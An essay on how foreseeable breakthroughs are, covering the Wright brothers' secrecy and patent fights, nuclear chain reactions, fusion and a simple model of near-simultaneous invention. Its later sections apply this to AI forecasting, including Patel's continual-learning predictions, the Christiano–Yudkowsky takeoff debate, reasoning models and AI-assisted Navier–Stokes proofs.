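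Curtiss had more direct contact with the Wrights. When he visited Dayton in September 1906, the brothers showed him photographs of their machines in flight, and he asked so many questions that his companion teased him. He later joined a group of experimenters led by Bell. *Letter to Mabel* shows that the group went through the Wrights' published letters. Bittlingmayer (1988) says in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* that the group knew of the Wrights' patent but had doubts about wing warping. Bell suggested ailerons, hinged flaps on the wings. The French builder Robert Esnault-Pelterie had tried a rudimentary form in 1904 on a glider based on the Wrights'.

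Wilbur finally flew in public near Le Mans on August 8, 1908. The French pilots who watched saw at once that he turned far more easily than they did. Farman had already flown a circuit and stayed up for 20 minutes, so *The French Connection* goes a little too far when it claims that French builders made successful powered aeroplanes only after the Wrights had shown them how to control one. But the demonstrations clearly mattered. Louis Blériot was in the crowd, and the monoplane in which he crossed the English Channel a year later had warping wings.

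### How the lead was lost

By the autumn of 1905 the Wrights had an aeroplane worth selling, and they decided to keep it secret until they had a buyer. They made their last flight of the year on October 16. Three days later, Wilbur Wright told Chanute that they had "never had any intention" of showing the machine before agreeing on a sale. In November they took it apart, and they didn't fly again until May 1908.

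The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* describes the negotiations in detail. In December 1905 a French syndicate agreed to pay $200,000 for an aeroplane to give to the French government, which wanted one because of a dispute with Germany over Morocco. A French commission came to Dayton in March 1906. The brothers refused to fly, but the commission talked to witnesses, looked at photographs and recommended the purchase. By then the Moroccan crisis had passed. The French asked for another year to decide and a guarantee that the machine would reach 600 feet, and the Wrights refused.

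The Wrights then offered the British one aeroplane for $100,000 and the data for building more for another $100,000. The British officer who came to Dayton was impressed but thought the price far too high, and Britain spent the money on its own research. American officials answered the Wrights' offers as if the brothers were asking for a grant to develop a flying machine.

The Wrights' terms were more reasonable than they sound, because a buyer would owe nothing if the machine failed to perform as promised. A public flight would also have shown rivals what to copy. The obvious alternative was to compete for prizes, but these were small. The Wrights could easily have used their 1905 machine to win the French prize for a one-kilometre circuit, which was 50,000 francs (a little under $10,000), or about a twentieth of what they were asking France to pay.

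The brothers had doubts of their own. Around the end of 1905, while discussing an exclusive sale to one government, Wilbur told Chanute that it was "very repugnant" to think of hiding the invention until it was useless. But he still defended the policy in January 1908, when he wrote to Chanute that the negotiations would probably have ended the same way at half the price, or even a quarter. The British response makes that hard to believe.

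Early in 1908 the Wrights signed contracts with the US Army and a French syndicate, and their secrecy ended. Wilbur's longest flight that year covered about 125 kilometres. For a few months, the brothers again had the best aeroplane in the world, and it was widely recognised as such.

The Wrights then went to court over their American patent, which they had applied for before their first powered flight and received in May 1906. It claimed any system that moved the outer parts of the wings in opposite directions, so the Wrights argued that it covered ailerons too. They sued Curtiss in 1909. A judge ordered him to stop in January 1910, but an appeal court lifted the order that June. The Wrights won at trial in 1913 and on appeal in January 1914. Curtiss then made a small change to how his ailerons worked, so the Wright company had to bring a new case.

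Chanute said in a newspaper interview, quoted in a note to one of his letters to Wilbur, that he was sorry to see the brothers suing other experimenters and staying out of contests that others were winning. The remark damaged their long friendship with him.

The Wrights also changed their designs slowly. They launched from a rail until 1910, long after European machines had wheels, and they kept using wing warping until 1915. By then, Bittlingmayer says, everyone else had moved to ailerons. Wilbur died of typhoid in May 1912. In February 1914, after several fatal crashes, the US Army stopped flying aeroplanes with the propeller behind the pilot, the layout the Wrights had always used. Orville sold the company the next year.

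### The record books and the armies

Official records show how quickly the lead changed hands. They leave out the Wrights' flights of 1903 to 1905, which no official observer saw.

| End of year | Longest official flight | Highest official speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 0.2 km, Santos-Dumont | 41 km/h, Santos-Dumont |
| 1907 | 0.8 km, Farman | 53 km/h, Farman |
| 1908 | 125 km, Wilbur Wright | 53 km/h, Farman |
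| 1909 | 234 km, Farman | 77 km/h, Blériot |
| 1910 | 585 km, Tabuteau | 110 km/h, Leblanc |
| 1911 | 740 km, Gobé | 133 km/h, Nieuport |
| 1912 | 1,011 km, Fourny | 174 km/h, Védrines |
| 1913 | 1,021 km, Seguin | 204 km/h, Prévost |

From the end of 1909 onwards, French pilots in French aeroplanes held every record in the table. Blériot had flown across the Channel that July. A month later, Farman won the distance prize at the first big international air meeting, in Reims, by flying 180 kilometres. The Wright brothers stayed away, but three French pilots flew Wright machines there.

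The Wrights lost their lead before the United States did. Curtiss won the main speed race at Reims in August 1909, so an American aeroplane was still among the fastest in the world. When the same race was held in Chicago in 1912, no American aeroplane took part.

European governments were meanwhile buying many aircraft. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015) quotes the aviation historian Tom Crouch on a congressional study of what each country spent on aeronautics from 1908 to 1913. Germany came first with $28 million, and Britain was sixth with $3 million. The United States was thirteenth with $435,000, behind Chile, Greece and Brazil. The figures include airships, on which Germany spent heavily, so they exaggerate the difference in spending on aeroplanes. But even Britain spent about seven times as much as the United States.

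Counts of military aircraft when war broke out in August 1914 vary depending on whether they include trainers and machines under repair. Germany and Russia probably had around 250 each and France about 150. Britain sent about 60 to France with its army. The American army and navy together had perhaps two dozen.

### Whether the patent fight held America back

The standard account blames much of the damage on the Wrights' lawsuits. Lemley says the suits delayed the better aeroplanes of Curtiss and others "by over a decade". That figure can't be right as stated, because the Wrights first sued Curtiss in 1909 and the dispute ended eight years later, in 1917.

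It ended with a *patent pool*, an agreement by companies to let one another use their patents. The Wright-Martin Company, which had acquired the Wrights' patent, demanded royalties from other manufacturers. According to Bittlingmayer, it asked for $1,000 per aeroplane and sometimes got it, and some firms hesitated to take government contracts for fear of lawsuits. The country was about to enter the First World War, and the government wanted aircraft. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* recounts that in March 1917 a federal advisory committee proposed a pool with a royalty of 1.25 percent, while Wright-Martin wanted 5 percent. Wright-Martin gave in after Congress moved to take over the patents.

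The pool began with 130 patents. Members paid $200 for each aeroplane they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss's company and $25 to the association that ran the pool. Payments to each company would stop once they totalled $2 million, and both companies had reached that limit by 1933. Members could use nearly all later patents for free.

Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject the standard account of a *hold-up*, in which patent owners block an industry, or charge it far too much, because nobody can build without their permission. They argue that officials invented the hold-up to get cheap access to the patents. Their summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), adds that the Wrights licensed their patent early and widely. After winning in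 court, the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, and he built the leading American aircraft business.

*The Patent Wars* also reports their evidence that production, investment and patenting all rose in the years before 1917, and that manufacturers told the government they were ready to fill larger orders. They point out that a 5 percent royalty was not unusually high, since European manufacturers often paid more for aviation patents and the US military was paying 18 percent on machine guns.

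The best reply comes from Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), a post by a former lawyer for a technology trade association. It cites a *New York Times* report from December 1916 that Wright-Martin wanted 5 percent of each manufacturer's revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The minimum would have hurt small firms most. It would have made no difference to a company with sales of $200,000, but one that sold five aeroplanes at $8,000 each would have owed a quarter of its revenue. The post also quotes a 1914 newspaper report that American aviation had been "dormant" since the ruling for Orville because people in the industry were afraid to act.

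So the threat was real, at least for small manufacturers. But a demand made in December 1916 can't explain why America was already far behind in 1912. The rising production that Katznelson and Howells describe doesn't prove that the patent was harmless, because much of the growth after 1914 came from European war orders, and production might have risen faster without the patent.

Comparing countries is more informative, because the Wrights won their main cases in the United States but not elsewhere. If the suits had discouraged American inventors, aviation patenting should have differed between the United States and other countries. Meyer finds no clear difference, though the work is preliminary and the lawsuits could also have led people to patent more.

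Flying boats are a better test of whether the Wrights' patent held American builders back. The patent applied to them just as it did to other aeroplanes, yet Curtiss's flying boats were good enough for American naval pilots to use in the war. They are the only American design Crouch exempts from the general failure. Their buyers included the American and British navies, so an American builder with customers could keep up despite the patent.

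Crouch's explanation, that hardly anyone in America was paying for aircraft, is therefore more convincing than blaming the patent fight. Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020) adds that the Army left aviation to its under-resourced Signal Corps, and that American factories had trouble building European designs because these depended on skilled handwork. The lawsuits probably did some further harm to an industry that was already weak.

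Katznelson and Howells also suggest that the pool itself may have held back innovation, because patenting fell and sales grew little in the decade after 1917. This argument is weaker than the rest of their case, because by Meyer's counts aviation patents were falling from 1912, well before the pool, and the end of the war left the market full of surplus aeroplanes.

### Bound to erode, or wasted?

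One way to judge the Wrights' choices is by how long others took to beat the brothers' best flights. The Wrights flew 260 metres in December 1903, and Farman beat that distance 46 months later. They flew 39 kilometres in October 1905, and he beat that after 36 months. Wilbur flew 125 kilometres in December 1908, and French pilots beat that after only eight months.

This favours the view that the technical lead was bound to erode once rivals could watch. Archdeacon had predicted that engineers would copy the best working machines "from A to Z" and that patents wouldn't stop them, in remarks translated in a note to Chanute's letter to Wilbur of January 1908. Patents did give weak protection in Europe. The German Patent Office cancelled the main claim of the Wrights' German patent because a French journal had reported Chanute's talk in 1903.

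Secrecy, then, probably made the technical lead last longer, but the brothers used the time badly. Between 1905 and 1908 they worked on engines and built several new aeroplanes, but these were still close to the 1905 design, and the brothers got no practice in the air. If they had spent those years flying in private and improving the machine, Wilbur might have arrived in France with an aeroplane that took rivals much longer to match.

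Better choices might still not have given the Wrights a lasting business. The US Army paid a base price of $25,000 for its first Wright aeroplane. The United States spent enough on aviation from 1908 to 1913 to buy only 17 aeroplanes at that price. The large customers were in Europe, where governments preferred to support their own manufacturers. The Wrights could have continued selling licences there, but that would have done little to keep America ahead.

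The Wrights' case also counts against the no-lead argument, but in a different way from the telephone. The Wrights had no rival within three years and kept very little of their lead, whereas Bell kept a monopoly for years despite having a rival within hours. In these two cases, the gap between the first and second inventors was almost no help in predicting whether the first would keep the lead.

Better evidence could show which of the two readings is right. Wilbur believed that an independent solution would take at least five years, but nobody can check this now, because the flights of 1908 revealed the Wrights' solution to everyone. The best evidence left would be the dated drawings and workshop records of Farman, Voisin and Blériot. If these men were already working out proper controls in the spring of 1908, the Wrights would have lost their lead within months whatever they did. If they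 redesigned their machines only after watching Wilbur at Le Mans, the brothers had more time than they used.

The files of the French and British war ministries are the place to look for why the Wrights lost sales. If officials turned them down mainly because they hadn't seen the machine fly, a private demonstration in 1906 would have been worth the risk. The Centennial Commission gives that reason for the failure of talks with Britain in February 1906, while the Park Service blames the price for the failure that August.

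Engines help explain why the United States as a whole lost its lead, because neither the Wrights' patent nor the patent pool covered them. The French Gnome engine powered many of the record-breaking aeroplanes of 1910 to 1913, and American builders had nothing as good. This suggests that the cause was money rather than the lawsuits, which would be expected to hold back American airframes but not engines.

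## Knowing which component is missing and knowing when it will arrive

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers in Chicago what flying machines still lacked. He later recalled telling Orville that same year that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a little over two years later. Wilbur had largely identified what was missing, but his estimate of how long it would take was about twenty times too long.

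People who say that a breakthrough was foreseeable may mean any of three things. *Naming the goal* is saying that something, such as flight or nuclear power, will be possible. *Naming the missing component* is saying what the field still needs to reach the goal. *Dating* is saying when it will happen. The conclusion of the foresight argument is only that people can name the missing component. A government deciding what to spend this year usually also wants to know the date.

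To test these abilities, we need to know what people wrote before the event, since almost everyone remembers having seen it coming.

### What people wrote about flight

Octave Chanute, the engineer who later corresponded with the Wrights, published *Progress in Flying Machines* in 1894, a review of nearly every attempt at flight up to that time. In its conclusion, he divided the problem into ten parts, from the resistance of the air to landing safely anywhere, and described how far inventors had got with each.

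A few years earlier, most engineers would have said that the missing component was a light enough motor. The lightest engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1894 Lawrence Hargrave had built a steam engine that weighed 10.7 pounds per horsepower, and Hiram Maxim had one that weighed eight. Chanute calculated that a motor could weigh up to 50 pounds per horsepower, because experiments suggested that each horsepower could hold up about 100 pounds of aeroplane, and about half of that weight could go to the motor and its fuel. The Wrights' 1903 engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

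Chanute therefore named equilibrium, meaning keeping the machine balanced in gusty air, as the most important problem left. Almost every practical failure in the book had come from a lack of balance. He expected inventors to solve the problem with fixed, curved wings, first on a glider and later with a motor, which is the order the Wrights followed. On timing, he wrote only that success might come "perhaps at no very distant day", and it came nine years later.

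But Chanute had named a function, not the part that would perform it. He knew that something had to keep the machine balanced, and he hoped it would be automatic. The two devices he listed for sideways balance, a keel and wings set in a shallow V, don't resemble the Wrights' wing warping.

His forecasts of speed were good too. He expected 40 to 60 miles an hour soon after the first motor-driven machines succeeded, and perhaps 100 to 150 eventually. The official record was 48 in 1909 and 127 in 1913. He was much worse at predicting what people would do with aeroplanes. He thought they would probably never compete economically with trains and ships, and that they would make wars less frequent.

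Wilbur Wright's Chicago lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), identified three difficulties in building a flying machine: wings, power, and balance and steering. Wright considered the first two solved "to a certain extent". Once inventors had worked out the third, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

Even this list was too short. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. In the lecture Wright suggested that the standard tables of lift were wrong, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts that the brothers then had to build their own apparatus to get correct figures. They also had to work out how to design an efficient propeller, although Wright had told the engineers that people already knew how to build "engines and screws" good enough for the job. The best-informed person in the field had named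 the main gap correctly but left out two others that took months of work.

The lecture doesn't predict when people would fly. The fifty-year estimate comes from a speech Wright gave in Paris in November 1908, when his success had made it a good story. In another account, he said on the train home from the 1901 trials that men would not fly within a thousand years. Both figures were recalled later, and if he did give either at the time, it would have reflected a bad summer more than any calculation. The glider had sometimes turned the opposite way from what he intended, and he had cut his forehead in a crash.

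People outside this small group did much worse. On October 9, 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's machine first fell into the Potomac, a *New York Times* editorial called the launch a "ridiculous fiasco", according to IFLScience. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and that mathematicians and mechanics might therefore need "from one million to ten million years". The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared, as EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* points out.

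The editorial is poor evidence that nobody can foresee anything, though people like to cite it as proof. The writer was at least half joking, assumed that engineers progress as slowly as evolution does, and said almost nothing about how a flying machine works.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb is a more serious case. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as believing he had shown that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. But the Wrights built theirs from wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Newcomb was wrong about whether the goal was achievable, even though Chanute had already published figures suggesting that it was within reach.

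According to the foresight argument, a well-informed observer could have seen what several insiders saw. In the case of flight, an observer who read Chanute and believed him could have done so, but one who trusted the more eminent scientist would have concluded that there was no missing component to look for.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, was as well informed about nuclear physics as anyone alive. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine".

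He had a good reason. Physicists in his Cambridge laboratory had split nuclei the year before by firing protons at them. A proton that hit its target could release much more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right that this method would never run a power station, but he wrongly assumed there could be no other.

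Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and was annoyed by it. As he later told the story, the answer came to him that autumn while he was crossing a street. If an element's nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could produce four, and so on. After 80 doublings, a single neutron would have become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard may have embellished the detail about the street, but he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, so he certainly had the idea before anyone could make it work.

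Like Chanute, Szilard had named a function, but he didn't know which element would perform it. He thought beryllium was promising, and spent much of the next few years looking at it and other candidates without success. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, that there was no longer any need to keep it. That week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were finishing the experiments that revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium. Szilard heard about fission in January and withdrew the letter.

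Szilard, who understood best what was missing, gave up on it within days of its discovery. His knowledge was still very valuable, because he recognised at once what fission might mean. By mid-March 1939, one team in Paris and two in New York, including his, had found that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942.

The most accurate date came from H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and the first atomic engines come into use in 1953. Real reactors first generated electricity in the early 1950s. Wells didn't know about neutrons, which nobody discovered until 1932. If enough people write down dates, some of them will be right, so one accurate date is weak evidence that its author knew anything about timing.

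### Fusion: a known gap that stayed open

In both cases somebody filled the gap within a decade. But researchers can know what is missing for much longer without being able to supply it, as in controlled fusion.

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. By 1955 physicists knew it was possible, since it powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb. That year the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a reactor would need, which gave an unusually exact description of a component nobody yet had. For the easiest fuel, the temperature has to be more than 100 million degrees, and the fuel's density multiplied by the time it holds its heat has to exceed around 10²⁰ particle-seconds per cubic metre.

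Also in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British researchers announced that their ZETA machine had probably produced fusion, but they withdrew the claim within months.

American officials were more careful in a 1976 plan that made the date depend on money. They expected a demonstration reactor in 1990 with the greatest useful effort and in 2005 with a moderate effort, and thought the lowest level of spending might never produce a reactor. Spending soon fell far short of what the faster schedules required, so the plan never got a fair test, but anyone who had read only the dates would have been badly misled.

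In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired about 2 megajoules of laser light at a target containing fusion fuel and got about 3 megajoules back. It was the first laboratory experiment to get more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered to the target, and it came 47 years after Bhabha's deadline. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

From Lawson's target, researchers knew how far they had to go, but they learned how many ways the hot fuel could leak out only by building machines. Each large machine took years, whereas the Wrights could try a glider several times in a day and rebuild its wings within a week. As Chanute had pointed out, inventors could learn to balance a glider without paying for a motor. The date of a breakthrough depends heavily on how many useful attempts a field can make each year, and a description of the missing component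 doesn't include that rate.

### What near-ties say about timing

A simple model shows what simultaneity can tell us about timing. It is only an illustration. Suppose that N teams are looking for the same solution, and that each has the same constant hazard rate of h per year. The teams work independently and keep going after somebody else succeeds. The mean wait for the first success is then

1 / (N × h)

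After that, N − 1 teams are still searching, so the mean further wait for the second success is

1 / ((N − 1) × h)

The table shows what happens with different numbers of teams and different hazard rates.

| Teams | Hazard rate per year | Mean wait for the first success | Mean further wait for the second | Chance that the gap is under six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 18% |
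| 5 | 0.5 | 4.8 months | 6 months | 63% |
| 21 | 0.1 | 5.7 months | 6 months | 63% |

In this model, the average gap between the first and second success is always longer than the average wait for the first. If rivals typically finish six months apart, somebody should typically have succeeded within six months of the start, but inventors had usually been trying for much longer. At the rate in the table's second row, the chance that five teams would all search for ten years without success is about one in 70 billion.

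So if near-ties are common in a field that also goes long periods without success, the chances of success can't have been constant. Something must have raised everyone's chances shortly before each near-tie. The discovery of fission did this in 1939, and Riordan gives purified germanium much of the credit for the two transistors. As the last row of the table shows, the arrival of many new teams can have the same effect as a higher hazard rate, and many teams do join once a problem looks important.

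A single short gap is weak evidence of the higher hazard rate. With five teams, a gap of less than six months occurs about 18 percent of the time at the lower rate and is only about three and a half times as likely at the higher rate. Three short gaps in a row would be much better evidence, since the chance of that is about 25 percent at the higher rate and 0.6 percent at the lower. But this holds only if the three cases weren't chosen for their short gaps, which is how compilers of multiples choose cases.

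The model also leaves out the possibility that work accumulates. If every team has to get through the same ten steps, each team's chance of finishing rises as it goes, and teams that started together will tend to finish close together even without a late trigger. A leak can also produce a near-tie. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at what the teams were doing in the years before.

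### What to watch instead

Nobody can observe the near-tie, whatever its cause, until both teams have succeeded. A historian may infer from it that something changed a year or two earlier, but it comes too late to help a forecaster predict when the invention will arrive.

A forecaster can watch the prerequisites, though. Szilard's experience suggests that a forecaster could write down which function is missing, follow any research that might supply it, and expect several teams to move quickly once something does. The warning may be short. Szilard heard of fission about two months before he confirmed that it released extra neutrons, and nearly four years before a reactor ran.

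Such warnings will often be false or early. Someone who treated light engines as the sign that flight was near would have given a warning in 1894, nine years early, and someone who believed the first reports from ZETA would have given a false one. Watching prerequisites is useful mainly for noticing when a distant breakthrough has probably moved closer, even if its new date is vague.

### Patel on continual learning

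Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, has made unusually clear forecasts that treat the missing component and its arrival date separately. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he called the lack of *continual learning*, the ability to keep getting better at a job by doing it as human employees do, a huge bottleneck. A user could give an AI model written instructions, but most of what the model learned while working disappeared at the end of the session. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes.

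Patel then gave dates at which he would take an even bet: 2028 for AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing the missing receipts, and 2032 for AI that could learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work. AI companies have reasons to release innovations quickly, so he expected a "broken early version" of continual learning to come first and give him "lots of heads up".

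Readers accepted that the ability was missing more readily than they accepted the date predicted for it. In a comment on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), someone who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, agreed that it was missing but gave even odds of it arriving by the end of 2028. The commenter argued that AI would become better than people at programming, which would speed up AI research, so advances that seemed to belong in 2032 would come years earlier.

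Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in the same comments that he expected AI to automate AI research fully before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans. If so, continual learning was a real gap, but the most important development could come before that gap closed.

Six months later Patel was still confident that it did. In an essay reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that either models would soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, or AGI was not imminent. A reader commenting at the Dwarkesh Podcast quotes him as writing in the same essay that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

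In November 2026, Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicted that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said this was at least the better part of a decade away.

The component was still missing eleven days after that essay, when Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lacked basic learning abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor".

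Patel's estimate of how fast the search was going had changed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. Patel cites its conclusion that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI to do research. Anthropic had also reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Patel argues that AI research, like the parts of mathematics where AI has done best, has many goals that a computer can check, so AI can make progress through persistent trial and error.

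In the hazard model's terms, Patel had raised h and left the missing component as it was. In November 2026, his old date of 2032 was between five and six years away. If the whole field moved at double the old pace, that would shrink to a little under three years, ending close to 2030. This rough calculation assumes that one company's progress on well-defined tasks applies to everything, which it may not. It also leaves out the further rise in pace that Patel expects. Still, the date can move by years without any news about continual learning itself. The *AI 2027* writer had made much the same argument 17 months earlier.

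There were also signs of the early, broken versions that Patel had predicted. 张's September 2026 report on a discussion between Patel and three AI researchers, *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), describes how the software company Cursor updates its programming model, Composer. Every five hours the company tests a new version and releases it if it does better. *AI 2027* had predicted something like this, with companies adding another round of training every week and eventually every day.

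This doesn't count as a solution, for reasons given in the same report. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that after hundreds of small updates a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, changes the model less, so it preserves more of what the model learned earlier but adds little new knowledge.

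We don't yet know whether Patel named the right component. Greenblatt will have been right that the date didn't depend on it if AI takes over AI research while models still can't learn a job the way a new employee does. If research instead stalls until someone solves the forgetting problem, Patel's 2025 essay will have been more accurate than his 2026 one.

People who follow AI closely still disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel published on November 27, 2026, the forecaster Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his fellow forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

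## Near-simultaneous results in AI and the idea of one missing piece

Forecasters also disagree about whether finding the last missing component of advanced AI, if there is one, would cause a sudden jump.

Christiano thinks one missing piece probably wouldn't cause a sudden jump in AI capability. If a capability is obviously valuable, many teams will pursue it and soon use up the easy improvements. Weaker versions will also come first, because they are worth money too. If a company can raise a billion dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been profitable six months earlier to spend half a billion on one that only transformed the economy. Christiano expects even a new approach to give some warning, since new methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and in a big field people invest in them before they outperform the old ones. He isn't certain,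 and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the field and its investors can see where the valuable piece is. In his view, advances very often come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". The world spent huge sums on transport in 1903, but hardly any on the problem the Wrights were solving. AI companies could likewise spend a trillion dollars while one team tries something odd that the others have ignored. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for things people could know but few do.

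Part of this dispute is about how broadly to define a field. In 1903 many people worked on transport, but almost nobody worked on controlled gliding. Christiano can accept that progress in a small field comes in jumps, because he expects few of those jumps to matter much to the world as a whole. Yudkowsky's argument requires only one jump that matters that much.

### Close rivals and sudden jumps

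Simultaneity concerns the gap between two teams, while abruptness concerns the gap between one version of a technology and the next. Close finishes between AI labs are therefore not in themselves evidence for Christiano, even though he expects crowded races. Progress can be both simultaneous and abrupt, as when every lab scores 10 percent on a test in May and two of them score 70 percent in June. It can also be gradual with a lone leader, if one lab gains two points a month and its nearest rival is three years behind.

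A visible prize attracts rivals whatever the technology is like. Rivals make progress gradual only if a half-finished version is useful, and sometimes it isn't. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the nuclear reactor, where each neutron produces k new ones on average. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons is about 0.00005 times its starting value if k is 0.999, and about 22,000 times if k is 1.001. Two teams that piled up uranium at the same rate could cross the threshold of k = 1 in the same week, and both would see a jump.

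Two labs can each make a sudden advance in the same month, so a short gap between them is little evidence that the next advance will be gradual. The short gap may be evidence that researchers in the field could see the missing piece, but only if the labs worked independently.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math exam for American high-school students. The full version of o1 solved 74 percent on the first attempt.

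This looked abrupt to outsiders, but OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising steadily as it trained the model for longer and gave it more time to think, so weaker versions had existed inside the company. Christiano acknowledged that private work can look like a jump from outside, but thought this was becoming rarer.

OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On January 20, 2025, a little over four months later, two Chinese companies released models that did about as well on the same exam. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80 percent and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 percent. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Moonshot published a detailed technical report but not the model's weights.

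The two recipes were very similar. Both companies used problems with answers that a computer could check, had their models try each problem several times, and reinforced the reasoning behind the better attempts. Neither recipe involved scoring each step of the reasoning or searching through a tree of possible next steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one of these techniques, partly because OpenAI had published research on scoring steps in 2023. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both and got little benefit from either.

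Neither company's work was strictly independent of OpenAI's, because both knew that o1 worked before they finished their own models. They also knew that reinforcement learning was the main method and that more computing power would help. But much of the other knowledge they needed was already public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems if they write out their steps, and DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning method behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1.

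OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it hadn't done so deliberately, though the web pages in its training data included some text that those models had written. Training on such output may have helped R1 a little, but DeepSeek could hardly have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI never showed it.

Comparing DeepSeek and Moonshot with each other is a better test. Both showed early reasoning models in November 2024, and neither published its recipe until January 2025. The close match between their recipes suggests that the simple recipe was fairly easy to find once people knew a reasoning model was possible. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have picked out that recipe before o1.

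The recipe also may not have been the one missing piece. A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, solved only 47 percent of the exam after DeepSeek gave it similar training. The much larger model on which DeepSeek built R1 came out in December 2024. By then, DeepSeek had had the learning method for most of a year, so its last missing component may have been a model strong enough to benefit from it.

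### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they can take the form

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. If ν is zero, the equations become the Euler equations, which mathematicians often study as a step towards the harder problem.

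According to Scientific American, most experts left out f because they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow blows up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, thought it might matter. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that by 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations blow up by combining infinitely many layers of flow. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the total force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

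Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this approach with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated in a private capacity. They used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On August 15, 2026, they obtained a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force. They were still trying to make the proof readable when news of it got out.

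OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that two of the Clay prize problems had been solved. OpenAI had been training a model that was unusually good at mathematics, so it set the model to work on all the open Clay problems. Nearly 100 agents (copies of the model working together) solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 had a proof of blow-up with a smooth force.

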